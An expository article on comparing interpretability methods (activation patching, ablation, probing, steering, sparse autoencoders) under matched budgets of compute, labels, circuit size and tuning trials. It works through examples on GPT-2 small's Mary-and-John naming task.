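# Same-budget baselines for comparing interpretability methods

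## Patching, ablation, probing and steering, and what a baseline tests

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In one part of it, mechanistic interpretability, researchers read the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, or overwrite some of them to see how the answer changes. Several methods do this for overlapping purposes, so papers often compare them. A baseline is whatever a researcher compares a method against. A same-budget baseline works under the same limits as the method, such as the same amount of computation or number of labelled examples, because a method with more resources may win for that reason alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and lists missing baselines among its persistent problems.

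### The model and the example sentence

The methods below work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. An activation is any value the network computes while processing a particular input, whereas the weights stay the same for every input after training.

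Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head carries information between tokens: it assigns weights to the current token and those before it, and copies in a transformed mixture of their vectors. The MLP transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to a running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

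$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The final vector is therefore the sum of the components' contributions. A researcher can remove or replace one head's contribution and then run the later layers on the result.

The running example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". It adapts a sentence from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which here is Mary's logit minus John's. The average over 100,000 sentences of this form was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

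### Patching and ablation: does this component affect the output?

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. The recipe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) starts with two similar prompts. Here, the clean prompt is the example sentence, and the corrupted prompt changes one word: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The right answer is now John. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt while overwriting one activation, such as the output of one head at the last token, with the saved value. If the logit difference falls, that head carried information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. Repeating this for all 144 heads shows which ones carry such information.

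Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, and patching a single head lowers the clean run's logit difference to 1.4. That drop of 2.1 is 30% of the 7-point gap between the runs. Papers often report this percentage instead of the raw change.

Noising patches corrupted values into a clean run to test whether an activation is necessary. Denoising patches clean values into a corrupted run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The results can differ a lot. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one has no effect, so only denoising reveals them. If both heads are required, restoring one has no effect, so only noising reveals them. The corrupted prompt also limits what the experiment can find. Changing "Mary" to "Alice" locates where the model represents the name, but swapping names can't locate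 components that only detect that the sentence is in English.

Attribution patching estimates the same effects with gradients, for all components at once. If $a$ is a component's activation and $F$ the logit difference, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. This treats the rest of the network as a straight line around the clean activation, which saves most of the cost and is sometimes badly wrong. Suppose a head at the last token puts nearly all its attention on "Mary". A tiny change in what the head looks for barely moves that attention, so the gradient is close to zero, yet swapping in the whole value from the other sentence could move the attention to "John". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, found misses of this sort, and others in which a component's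 direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. They use the estimates as a filter and check the largest ones with real patches.

Ablation removes a component's contribution without copying in anything from a second sentence. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average as a constant. They computed their averages on sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no repeated name.

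Researchers can also use ablation to test a whole set of components by removing everything outside it. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that its discoverers say carries out a task. Its faithfulness is the share of the full model's task behaviour that it reproduces alone. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit reached 87%.

An ablation that changes nothing may mean that the component has no effect, or that other components compensate for its loss. Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When they knocked out all three, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reran the task with new software. Patching the same three heads one at a time gave the three strongest negative effects of any heads in the model, but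 mean-ablating them together slightly raised the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520, instead of lowering it. The patching run held all the other heads at their clean values, so no backup head could respond, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

### Probing: is this information readable here?

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. In the example, the property could be whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The researcher collects many such sentences, records the residual stream $a$ at the last token in some layer, labels each recording, and fits a logistic regression:

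$$p(\text{second}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is present at that point in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Probe accuracy, however high, does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that people have taken good accuracy as evidence for several different things, including how the model achieves its behaviour, and that some of these inferences are much weaker than others. According to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), a larger classifier may also learn the task from its training labels, so that its score reflects the probe as well as the activations. Wang and colleagues established that the model uses the position of the repeated name in this sentence by swapping activations between sentences.

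### Steering: does a change here alter the behaviour?

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations during generation to change its behaviour. The vector is often the difference between two averages. In the example, the researcher averages the last-token activations over sentences that repeat the first name, then subtracts the average over sentences that repeat the second name to get $v$. The intervention replaces $a$ with $a + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The example sentence repeats the second name, John, so adding $v$ pushes the activation towards the state in which Mary is the repeated name. If the later layers use that direction, the model should become more likely to predict John.

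Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduced earlier work on "truth directions" in Meta's Llama-2-13B. Their steering vector is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. Adding it to the model's activations on false statements covered 88% of the gap between the baseline scores for TRUE and FALSE, and subtracting it on true statements covered 98%. This is strong evidence that the direction can control the answer, but weaker evidence about how the model normally arrives at it. Other structures in the model may represent the same concept, as Barez and colleagues caution about a similar direction for refusing requests. Steering can also have unintended effects, such as worse answers on unrelated questions.

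Probing and steering can use the same weight vector $w$. Computing $w \cdot a$ doesn't change the model's run, however accurate the probe. The probe becomes an intervention when the researcher adds a multiple of $w$ to the activations, or subtracts their component along $w$, and reruns the later layers. Even a direction that separates two classes well may have no effect on the output. The truth experiment used one difference of averages both to classify statements and to change the model's answers. Patching and ablation can also be used for either diagnosis or control. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats each as the same operation in both uses, with a different aim.

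### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It computes feature strengths $f$ from an activation $a$ and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training penalises both the error in $\hat{a}$ and the sum of the feature strengths, so most features are zero on any given token. Each feature's direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Mary is the recipient". They can read a feature like a probe, remove it as in ablation, or add its direction as in steering.

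In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found an SAE feature that predicted a model's failures well, but removing it did not fix them. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of the Mary-and-John type and looked for features that were more active when the model failed. The top feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", was active almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of those 45 prompts, against 7.5% of the rest. Removing the feature at every token changed accuracy on the 45 prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. This result does not support the explanation that the wrong sense of "keys" disrupts the choice of name.

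### Competing baselines and null interventions

A competing baseline is another method that tries to do the same job. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used logistic regression to predict failures from the 100 most informative SAE features, and compared the result with logistic regression on the raw 768 numbers of the residual stream. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.927 and the raw numbers 0.929, so the SAE did not improve prediction. Its features may still be easier for a person to understand, which this score does not measure.

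Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, describe a method that runs a limited number of real patches, measures the error of the gradient estimates on that sample, and adjusts the unchecked estimates accordingly. Their main baseline, "verify-more", uses the same budget to run real patches on the components with the largest estimates. This is a harder test than a comparison with uncorrected attribution patching, in which only the new method would benefit from extra measurements. The new method's average error was 17% to 26% lower than the baseline's on neurons of Google's Gemma-2-9B. This result is for the effects of single components, and Zhang and colleagues point out that accurate single effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit when many components change together.

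A baseline can also reveal a weak metric. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive version that lacked the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. The naive circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference and theirs came within 0.46, so this metric, faithfulness, gave no reason to prefer the fuller circuit. The naive circuit did worse only when they knocked out the same parts of the circuit and the full model and compared what remained. Both circuits did badly when the researchers searched for the most damaging knockouts.

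A null intervention is a random or scrambled change of the same size as the real one, and it shows what any change of that size would do. A researcher could ablate three random heads to check a claim about the three name mover heads, or add a random vector of the same length to check a steering vector. Barez and colleagues recommend using random components of matched size when testing whether a circuit is necessary, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes patches of unrelated states among the controls that strengthen a patching result.

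The same logic is easier to see in changes to the prompt. Wang and colleagues predicted from their circuit that the model would make more errors if both names appeared twice, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the gift. The model then favoured the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. To test whether any extra sentence would have had this effect, they made the same insertion with John's name. The rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone could not explain the errors.

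Beating a null intervention doesn't show that a method is worth using. A steering vector may beat every random vector of its length and still do worse than a plain instruction in the prompt. Testing the vector against a competing baseline, such as that instruction, would reveal this, but it wouldn't show why the vector works or whether a random vector would have done much the same. Papers often call both kinds of comparison "baselines". For example, the evaluation protocol of Barez and colleagues lists random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), individual neurons and supervised probes as baseline methods. Of these, only the random directions are a null intervention, and the rest are competing methods.

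### Kinds of budget

Methods being compared rarely start with the same resources. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) compared SAEs on the Mary-and-John task with feature dictionaries that they built from labels for the two names and their order. The labelled dictionaries gave better control over the model's answer. This result is a useful benchmark for how much control is possible, but it would be unfair to rank the two methods by it, because the SAEs were trained without labels. Makelov and colleagues also observe that an edit becomes trivial if it is allowed to change many features or replace the whole activation with the desired one.

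A budget, in what follows, is the resources or freedom that a comparison allows a method. A matched comparison makes a stated budget equal for all methods, within a stated tolerance. The budgets are:

- **Compute:** the number of model passes, plus any one-off training. A model pass is one run of the model forwards, and a backward pass, which computes gradients, counts as two unless a source counts differently.
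- **Circuit size:** the number of components or connections that a method may include in its circuit.
- **Strength:** how far an intervention may move the activations or the model's output.
- **Labels and capacity:** how many labelled examples a method may learn from, and how complex a function it may fit to them.
- **Tuning trials:** how many settings a researcher may try for a method before reporting the best one.

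## Why unequal budgets can produce a false ranking

Suppose a paper reports that method A beat method B, and that A had more of one of the budgets listed above. A's lead could come from the method, from the extra budget, or from both. The argument for matching budgets has three premises:

1. A method's score depends on its budget. Let $P_A(b)$ be the score that method A gets on average with budget $b$.
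2. A bigger budget usually raises the score and rarely lowers it.
3. Readers take a ranking to be about the methods. They want to know which one would score higher if both had the same budget.

If A had budget $b_A$ and B had budget $b_B$, the reported lead is $P_A(b_A) - P_B(b_B)$. Two things differ here at once, the method and the budget. Adding and subtracting $P_A(b_B)$, the score A would have had with B's budget, separates them:

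$$P_A(b_A) - P_B(b_B) = [P_A(b_B) - P_B(b_B)] + [P_A(b_A) - P_A(b_B)]$$

The first bracket is the difference between the methods, and the second is the gain from A's extra budget. The ranking is false if the first bracket is negative and the second is large enough to outweigh it. The two final scores aren't enough to tell whether this has happened, because both brackets contain $P_A(b_B)$, which nobody measured.

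Under the second premise, unequal budgets can produce a false ranking only when the winner had the larger budget. If A wins with the smaller budget, the second bracket is zero or negative, so the first must be at least as large as the reported lead. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about tuning, using the example of a language model that other researchers had tuned for 1,500 rounds. If a new model with less tuning beats it, the new model is better, but if the new model loses, the reason could be the model or the tuning.

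A method that wins with a smaller budget is not necessarily better, because increasing some budgets can make results worse. For example, steering too strongly can ruin a model's text, so a steering vector that wins with a weaker push may have won only because a stronger push damaged its competitor's text.

### Crossing curves: predicting the effect of removing heads

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) compares several ways to predict what happens when a researcher removes attention heads from GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task from the previous section. It uses 13 heads that earlier work had identified: three primary name movers, eight backup name movers, and two negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely. These heads form 8,192 possible sets, too many to test separately, so an estimator learns from a limited number of measurements and predicts the rest. Each measurement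 is the average drop in the logit difference, over 192 prompts, when one set of heads is mean-ablated.

The per-head estimator gives each head its own effect and adds up the effects of the heads in the set. The estimator called "P × E" works with groups instead. It uses the number of heads removed from each of the three groups, plus an interaction term for P, the primary name movers, and E, the negative name movers. The interaction term lets the effect of losing primary name movers depend on how many negative ones are missing as well. Erramilli tested both estimators on 320 sets that neither had seen. Their average errors, in logits, were:

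| Measurements | Per-head | P × E |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.846 | 1.333 |
| 40 | 0.675 | 0.544 |
| 80 | 0.496 | 0.406 |
| 160 | 0.486 | 0.394 |

The per-head estimator is better with 20 measurements and worse with 40 or more. Erramilli notes that 20 measurements are too few to determine all the coefficients of the richer estimators, and does not treat the 20-measurement row as evidence about how efficiently they learn. That row also comes from a single sequence of measurements, and another selection of 20 sets might have given quite different errors.

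A false ranking doesn't need the first row at all. Suppose a paper gave the per-head estimator 80 measurements and P × E only 40. The per-head estimator would win, with an error of 0.496 against 0.544, although it loses at every equal budget from 40 upwards. Taking the score to be minus the error, the decomposition is

$$0.048 = (-0.131) + 0.179$$

When both methods use 40 measurements, the per-head estimator is worse by 0.131. Its extra 40 measurements improved its result by 0.179, which put it slightly ahead.

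If the methods are instead compared at the larger budget, with 80 measurements each, the per-head estimator is worse by 0.090, so the size of the difference changes but the winner doesn't. The two versions of the decomposition can disagree when the curves cross. For example, if the per-head estimator had 40 measurements and P × E had 20, the per-head estimator would lead by 0.658. It leads by 0.487 at 20 measurements each, so most of its advantage seems to come from the method, but it trails by 0.131 at 40 each, so all of its advantage seems to come from the budget. Both calculations are right, and which of these two estimators is better depends on the number of measurements.

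### Tuning two identical methods

Tuning can produce a ranking even when the methods don't differ. Suppose two steering methods, A and B, are identical. Across possible settings, such as layer and strength, their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 points and a standard deviation of 2. A researcher tries 50 settings for A and 5 for B, and reports the best score of each.

The expected best of 50 draws from a normal distribution is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 5 draws is 1.16 above it. The researcher should expect best scores of about 84.5 for A and 82.3 for B, a gap of about 2.2 points. A will come out ahead about 10 times in 11, because each of the 55 trials is equally likely to be the best and 50 of them belong to A.

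The benefit of extra trials falls quickly. Going from 5 trials to 10 adds about 0.75 points here, and going from 50 to 100 adds about 0.5. Giving one method 100 trials and another 50 would therefore distort the comparison much less than giving them 50 and 5.

Researchers often rescore the winning settings on held-out data, meaning examples not used to choose them, in case they won by luck. Whether this removes the gap depends on why the scores vary.

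Suppose first that all the settings are equally good and their scores differ only by noise. Small test sets easily produce such noise, since a method that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 2 points on 400 random examples. The best setting scored highest by luck, which doesn't carry over to new examples. On held-out data, both methods' best settings fall back to about 80%, and the gap between them disappears.

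Now suppose that the settings really differ in quality, for example because the vector works at layer 15 and does little at layer 3. The winning settings then keep their scores on held-out data, so the gap of 2.2 points remains. A's chosen setting is better than B's, but the methods are still identical. B would on average have found an equally good setting with 50 trials too, so only equal tuning removes this gap.

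In most real cases, the gap comes partly from real differences and partly from noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of the gap that remains on held-out data equals the share of the variance that comes from real differences. If noise accounts for half of the variance, the gap would shrink from 2.2 points to 1.1.

Choosing and scoring a prompt on the same questions can inflate its lead over other prompts, and this inflation may account for some of the lead or nearly all of it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for better prompts for eleven open-weight language models on maths and law questions, and measured the best prompt's lead over a weighted average of all the shortlisted prompts. With random search on the maths questions, the lead was 3.06 points when they chose and scored the prompt on the same questions, and 2.25 points when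 they chose on half and scored on the other half, averaged over ten splits. Most of the lead remained, so the prompts probably did differ in quality. With a different search tool, DSPy, on the law questions, the lead fell from 1.01 points to 0.08, which suggests that it was nearly all noise. Some of each drop may instead come from having only half the questions to choose on, which makes it harder to find the best prompt.

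The choice of setting seems to make a large, real difference to how well steering works. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu et al., 2026) treats steering as a search over layers and strengths, with a default budget of 50 trials per concept. In each trial, the model generates text with the vector added at one layer and strength, and a second language model judges the result. A wide range of settings works well for some concepts, but for others a small change in layer or strength causes a steep drop in performance. Earlier evaluations often used one layer and strength for every concept, or a small set chosen by hand. Robertson and colleagues point out that a low score in such an evaluation could mean that the vector is weak or that a good vector was tested at the wrong setting. Running more trials can distinguish between these explanations, but using held-out prompts can't.

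Research on optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights during training, shows how badly uneven tuning can distort published comparisons. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) benchmarked 11 optimisers, many of which were reputed to be much faster than the usual choice, AdamW. Most of these advantages disappeared once every optimiser was thoroughly tuned. On the largest models tested, which had 1.2 billion parameters, even the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

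### Reporting the expected best score for every number of trials

Dodge and colleagues introduced the practice of reporting the expected best score against the number of trials. Earlier researchers had approximated the expected best score by repeated resampling. Dodge and colleagues replaced this with a formula that needs only the scores of trials the researcher has already run.

Suppose the trials use randomly chosen settings, and let $F(v)$ be the share of them that scored $v$ or less. The best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ exactly when all $n$ are at most $v$, which has probability $F(v)^n$. Writing $F(v^-)$ for the share that scored strictly less than $v$, the expected best is

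$$\hat{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v \, [F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n]$$

For example, suppose four trials scored 60, 62, 64 and 70. The expected score of one trial is their mean, 64, and the formula gives 66 for the best of two. This is slightly low because the formula allows the same trial to be picked twice. The better score averages 66.7 over the six pairs of different trials. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula is biased, found that it tends to underestimate, and derived an unbiased alternative.

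Dodge and colleagues used their formula to compare logistic regression with a convolutional neural network at sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. They ran 50 random settings of each. The best network reached 40.5% accuracy and the best logistic regression 39.8%, so a paper that reported only these numbers would have ranked the network first. But logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials.

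In another of their experiments, the budget was time, and each of three approaches was best at some budget. With less than two hours, fixed word vectors did best. Between about six hours and a day, using the outputs of a pretrained network, ELMo, without changing its weights did best. With ten days, training those weights further did best. An earlier paper had concluded that leaving the weights alone was preferable, but this was true only for the middle range.

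### Objection: any single budget is arbitrary

Giving each method 50 trials might produce a different ranking than giving each method 5. The choice of budget may therefore determine which method ranks first, so a comparison with equal budgets can mislead as badly as one with unequal budgets.

Plotting the whole curve answers this objection fairly well. If one method leads at every budget people might use, the choice among those budgets doesn't affect the ranking. For example, P × E has the lower error at 40, 80 and 160 measurements, by 0.131, 0.090 and 0.092. If the curves cross, the plot shows where, and readers can compare the methods at their own budget. The plot also shows whether error falls as the budget grows, so the second premise no longer has to be assumed.

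Recent optimiser benchmarks use such curves. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) plots the expected best speed-up of four optimisers for every budget from 1 to 100 trials. It does this for a search shared across all training tasks and again for a separate search on each task.

Comparing methods at a single training length can also be misleading. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that a method that reaches a certain quality twice as fast as its competitor may be slower to reach a slightly higher quality, or may never reach it. In their example, an image model learned faster at first with one setting than with another, but ended up worse.

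Curves end where the trials end, and Dodge and colleagues make no claims about larger budgets. The curves are also uncertain estimates. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that hold for the whole curve at once, whatever the distribution of the scores. In a 48-trial experiment in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), bands of this general kind became uninformative after only 8 trials. Assuming a particular shape for the distribution of good scores gave useful bands beyond all 48 trials, but this only works if the assumption is right. The point where two estimated curves cross can therefore be quite uncertain.

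### Objection: budgets have no common unit

Probes use labels, activation patching uses model passes, and tuning uses trials. Nobody knows how many passes a label is worth, so it may seem meaningless to say that a probe and a patching experiment had the same budget.

"Same budget" would be meaningless if it referred to one overall budget. A matched comparison only needs to equalize one kind of budget, such as labels, passes or trials, and it should name that kind. If method A beats method B while using no more of any of the three, A wins however they are weighted. If A used fewer labels but more passes, the ranking depends on how much each matters to the reader, so the most useful thing a paper can do is report both numbers.

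A harder version of the problem arises when methods get the same number of trials but their trials take different amounts of compute. In the sentiment experiment, one trial took 39 seconds on a graphics processor for the neural network and 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression. A researcher could have tested 25 logistic regressions in the time it took to test one network. For models of different sizes, *Show Your Work with Confidence* recommends multiplying the number of trials by the average compute per trial, measured for instance in arithmetic operations. This gives a fairer horizontal axis for the curves. The equivalent for interpretability methods is to count model passes, which a later section covers.

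Some advantages can't easily be converted in this way. For example, each trial is more useful to someone who already knows where to look. For steering, Robertson and colleagues took pairs of texts, one with the desired behaviour and one without, and measured how closely the differences between their activations agreed in each layer. Searching only the 15 layers with the closest agreement reduced the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by 39.8% on average. A researcher who has used a method for years may know which layers to try without measuring anything, and that knowledge doesn't appear in the count of trials.

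Dodge and colleagues raise the same problem for popular models, whose users have learned which ranges of settings are worth searching. They conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair. Matching budgets doesn't solve this problem, and neither does plotting a curve, since every point on the curve uses the same search ranges. Two methods with 50 trials each may still differ in how good their search ranges are. But if one has 50 trials and the other 5, they may differ in their search ranges and also differ in the number of trials.

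### Objection: different cost measures rank methods differently

Researchers who agree to match budgets can still measure them in different ways. Dehghani and colleagues compared three common measures for neural networks: parameter count, number of arithmetic operations, and speed. Universal Transformers reuse the same parameters in every layer, so they look efficient by parameter count but need a lot of computation. Switch Transformers have very many parameters but use only some of them for each token, so they look inefficient by parameter count and efficient by operations and speed.

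Parameter count and operations per image can even move in opposite directions within one design. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a token. Dehghani and colleagues list a version with 8-by-8-pixel patches that has 86.5 million parameters and needs 78.5 billion operations per image. The same design with 64-by-64-pixel patches has more parameters, 95.3 million, but needs only 0.93 billion operations.

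Matching on one measure can also handicap a baseline on another. Dehghani and colleagues cite an experiment with Perceiver IO, a model that saves computation by shortening its input. To match its compute, the experimenters had to shrink the baseline to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. A win over such a small baseline could come from the difference in size.

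A more recent example shows three budgets giving different results for the same two methods. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared a newer optimiser, Muon, with AdamW on two small language models and two small image models:

- **Equal data:** Muon won on all four models. Its average loss over training was between 3% and 22% lower.
- **Equal training time:** Muon won on the image models by about 20%, but AdamW won on the language models, by 3% and 7%. Muon's steps are slower, and it processed data at only 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed.
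- **Equal tuning:** With a single setting drawn at random from the 23 tried for each optimiser, Muon's expected result was 13.7% worse than its own best, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse. With ten settings, both figures were below 1%.

The equal-time comparison depends on software and hardware. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic implementation of Muon on one GPU, and they point out that a faster implementation would move the break-even point even if Muon learned no more from each example.

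These results don't contradict each other. The argument's premise was that a score depends on the kind of budget as well as the amount, so the ranking can change from one budget to another. A researcher who is short of data should care about the first result, and one who is renting hardware by the hour should care about the second.

A curve helps much less here than it did with the objection that any one budget is arbitrary, because someone still has to choose which cost goes on the horizontal axis. For example, Muon's curve can be below AdamW's at every amount of data but above it at most training times. Dehghani and colleagues recommend plotting results against every available cost measure. If the same method leads in every plot, the choice of measure doesn't matter. Otherwise, anyone who claims that one method is better has to specify which cost they mean.

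### Objection: some questions need no matching

The fourth objection, to the third premise, is that readers don't always want to know which method is better. Sometimes they want to know whether something is possible, such as whether any steering vector can make a model change its answer, or whether a model's activations contain a certain piece of information. One success settles such a question, regardless of the budget used. The labelled feature dictionaries of Makelov and colleagues are useful for this kind of question, and would have been less informative if limited to what a method without labels could do.

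This objection is right. The decomposition doesn't apply to such cases because there is no second score to subtract, but other checks still do. If the success was the best of many attempts, it needs to be tested on held-out data to rule out luck. It may also need a null intervention, and a limit on the method's freedom so that success isn't trivial.

A method that fails with a small budget might have succeeded with a larger one, so a claim that something is impossible should rest on a large search. Robertson and colleagues argue that researchers have been too quick to conclude that a single vector can't capture certain concepts, when a useful vector often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. Plotting the expected best score against the number of trials helps in judging such claims. If the score is still climbing at the last trial, the failure may only reflect the budget. If it has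 been flat for a long time, more trials of the same kind are unlikely to help, although a different range of settings might.

A paper that claims only that one vector can control the answer doesn't need to match budgets. If it also claims that another vector can't, it is ranking two methods and does need to match them. If the first vector had 50 trials and the second had 5, the difference may be due to the number of trials.

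## Compute: model passes and one-off training costs

Compute is the easiest of these budgets to count, because patching, ablation, probing and steering all work by running the model. As before, a backward pass counts as two model passes. Some methods also need one-off training, which is harder to compare because its importance depends on how often people use the result.

### Counting passes

On the Mary-and-John task, patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads exactly requires one forward pass on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one for each head. That is 146 passes per prompt pair, or 14,600 for 100 pairs. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, regardless of the number of heads. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to 4 forward passes per pair, or 400 for all 100 pairs.

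Suppose the budget is 1,400 units. Exact patching covers all the heads on 9 pairs and runs out of budget during the tenth. Attribution patching covers all the heads on all 100 pairs with 400 units, and the remaining 1,000 are enough for exact patches on all 100 pairs of the ten heads with the largest estimates.

The nine-pair result has no approximation error, but its sampling error is about 3.3 times as large as it would be with 100 pairs. The other result is exact for ten heads and approximate for the other 134. It can miss an important head whose estimate is too small to make the shortlist.

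The gap widens with finer components. The example sentence has 14 tokens, so patching each head at each token separately takes 2,016 patches instead of 144, while attribution patching still takes 4 units. In an extreme case from Kramár and colleagues, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt.

The other methods have their own counts:

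| Method | Model passes |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation of $N$ components, one at a time | $N + 1$ per prompt |
| Mean ablation | the same, plus one for each prompt in the average |
| Probing | one per labelled example, which can serve every layer |
| Steering vector from a difference of averages | one per example |
| Testing one layer and strength for steering | one generated answer per prompt, plus the judge's reading of it |

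For steering, the search usually takes more compute than the vector. Computing a vector from 100 examples takes 100 passes. Robertson and colleagues' default search uses 50 trials, so with 20 prompts per trial the steered model would generate 1,000 answers and the judge would read each one. If the judge has ten times as many parameters as the steered model, each reading takes roughly as much compute as ten passes of the steered model over the same text. A paper that reports only the 100 passes leaves out almost all of the compute.

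Pass counts are only a rough guide to running time. Patching a head in layer 10 doesn't affect layers 1 to 9, so a program that has stored their results only has to rerun the rest. Averaged over 12 layers, an exact patch then takes a little over half a pass, so 1,400 units would cover 17 pairs instead of 9.

Batching can matter more. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the correction method Guided-AP, timed both kinds of patching on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B. Their totals work out to 4 to 9 milliseconds for each exact patch and about 0.3 seconds for the attribution estimates of a whole layer. Based on the pass count, the estimates should take as long as 4 exact patches, but they took as long as 33 to 75. A likely reason is that a GPU can process many patched copies of a prompt at once, which reduces the time per patch. Attribution patching is still far faster than exactly patching each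 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer, but its advantage is smaller than expected from the pass count, so reporting both passes and seconds is worthwhile.

### The cost of verified recall

A cheap estimate is only useful if it leads the researcher to the right components. Kramár and colleagues combined accuracy and compute into one measure, the cost of verified recall. The researcher first estimates the effect of every component, then patches components exactly in order of estimated size, largest first. The cost of finding the $K$ components with the largest true effects is

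$$C(K) = C_{\text{est}} + \max_{i \,\in\, \text{true top } K} r(i)$$

where $C_{\text{est}}$ is the cost of the estimates and $r(i)$ is component $i$'s place in the estimated ranking. The lowest-placed member of the true top $K$ determines how far down the ranking the researcher has to go.

This makes underestimating an important component much worse than overestimating an unimportant one. The overestimate wastes one check, but the underestimate forces the researcher to check everything ranked above the important component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated tokens and has the seventh-largest true effect on the Mary-and-John task. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Finding the true top seven therefore takes at least 27 checks per prompt pair, plus 4 units for the estimates,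 which is still much less than 146.

The measure is for benchmarks, since calculating $C(K)$ requires knowing every true effect. In ordinary use, researchers don't know whether they have found all of the top $K$ components. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the unchecked components and using the results to put an upper confidence bound on the largest effect still missing. The budget should include these extra passes.

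Their improved method, AtP\*, uses more compute for the estimates to miss fewer components. One fix recomputes the attention weights exactly instead of relying on their gradient, and this takes less compute than two forward passes. The other, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking that layer's gradient each time, so effects that cancelled out in the original estimate no longer do. On GPT-2 small, AtP\* takes just under 30 units a pair in total, or just under 19 if the program reuses intermediate results. For 100 pairs, even the lower figure adds up to more than the 1,400 units in the example above.

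### Competing baselines for AtP\*

Exhaustive patching in random order is a weak competitor for a method that ranks components first, so Kramár and colleagues also built cheaper alternatives:

- **Iterative:** patch components one at a time in random order. With many prompt pairs, a better version measures each component on one new pair at a time, then fully checks those with the largest averages so far.
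- **Subsampling:** patch random sets of components together. The estimate for a component is the average effect of the sets that include it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. Each pass provides some information about every component.
- **Blocks:** divide the components into fixed groups, patch each group as a whole, and check the members of the groups with the largest effects first.
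- **Hierarchical:** do the same with groups inside larger groups.

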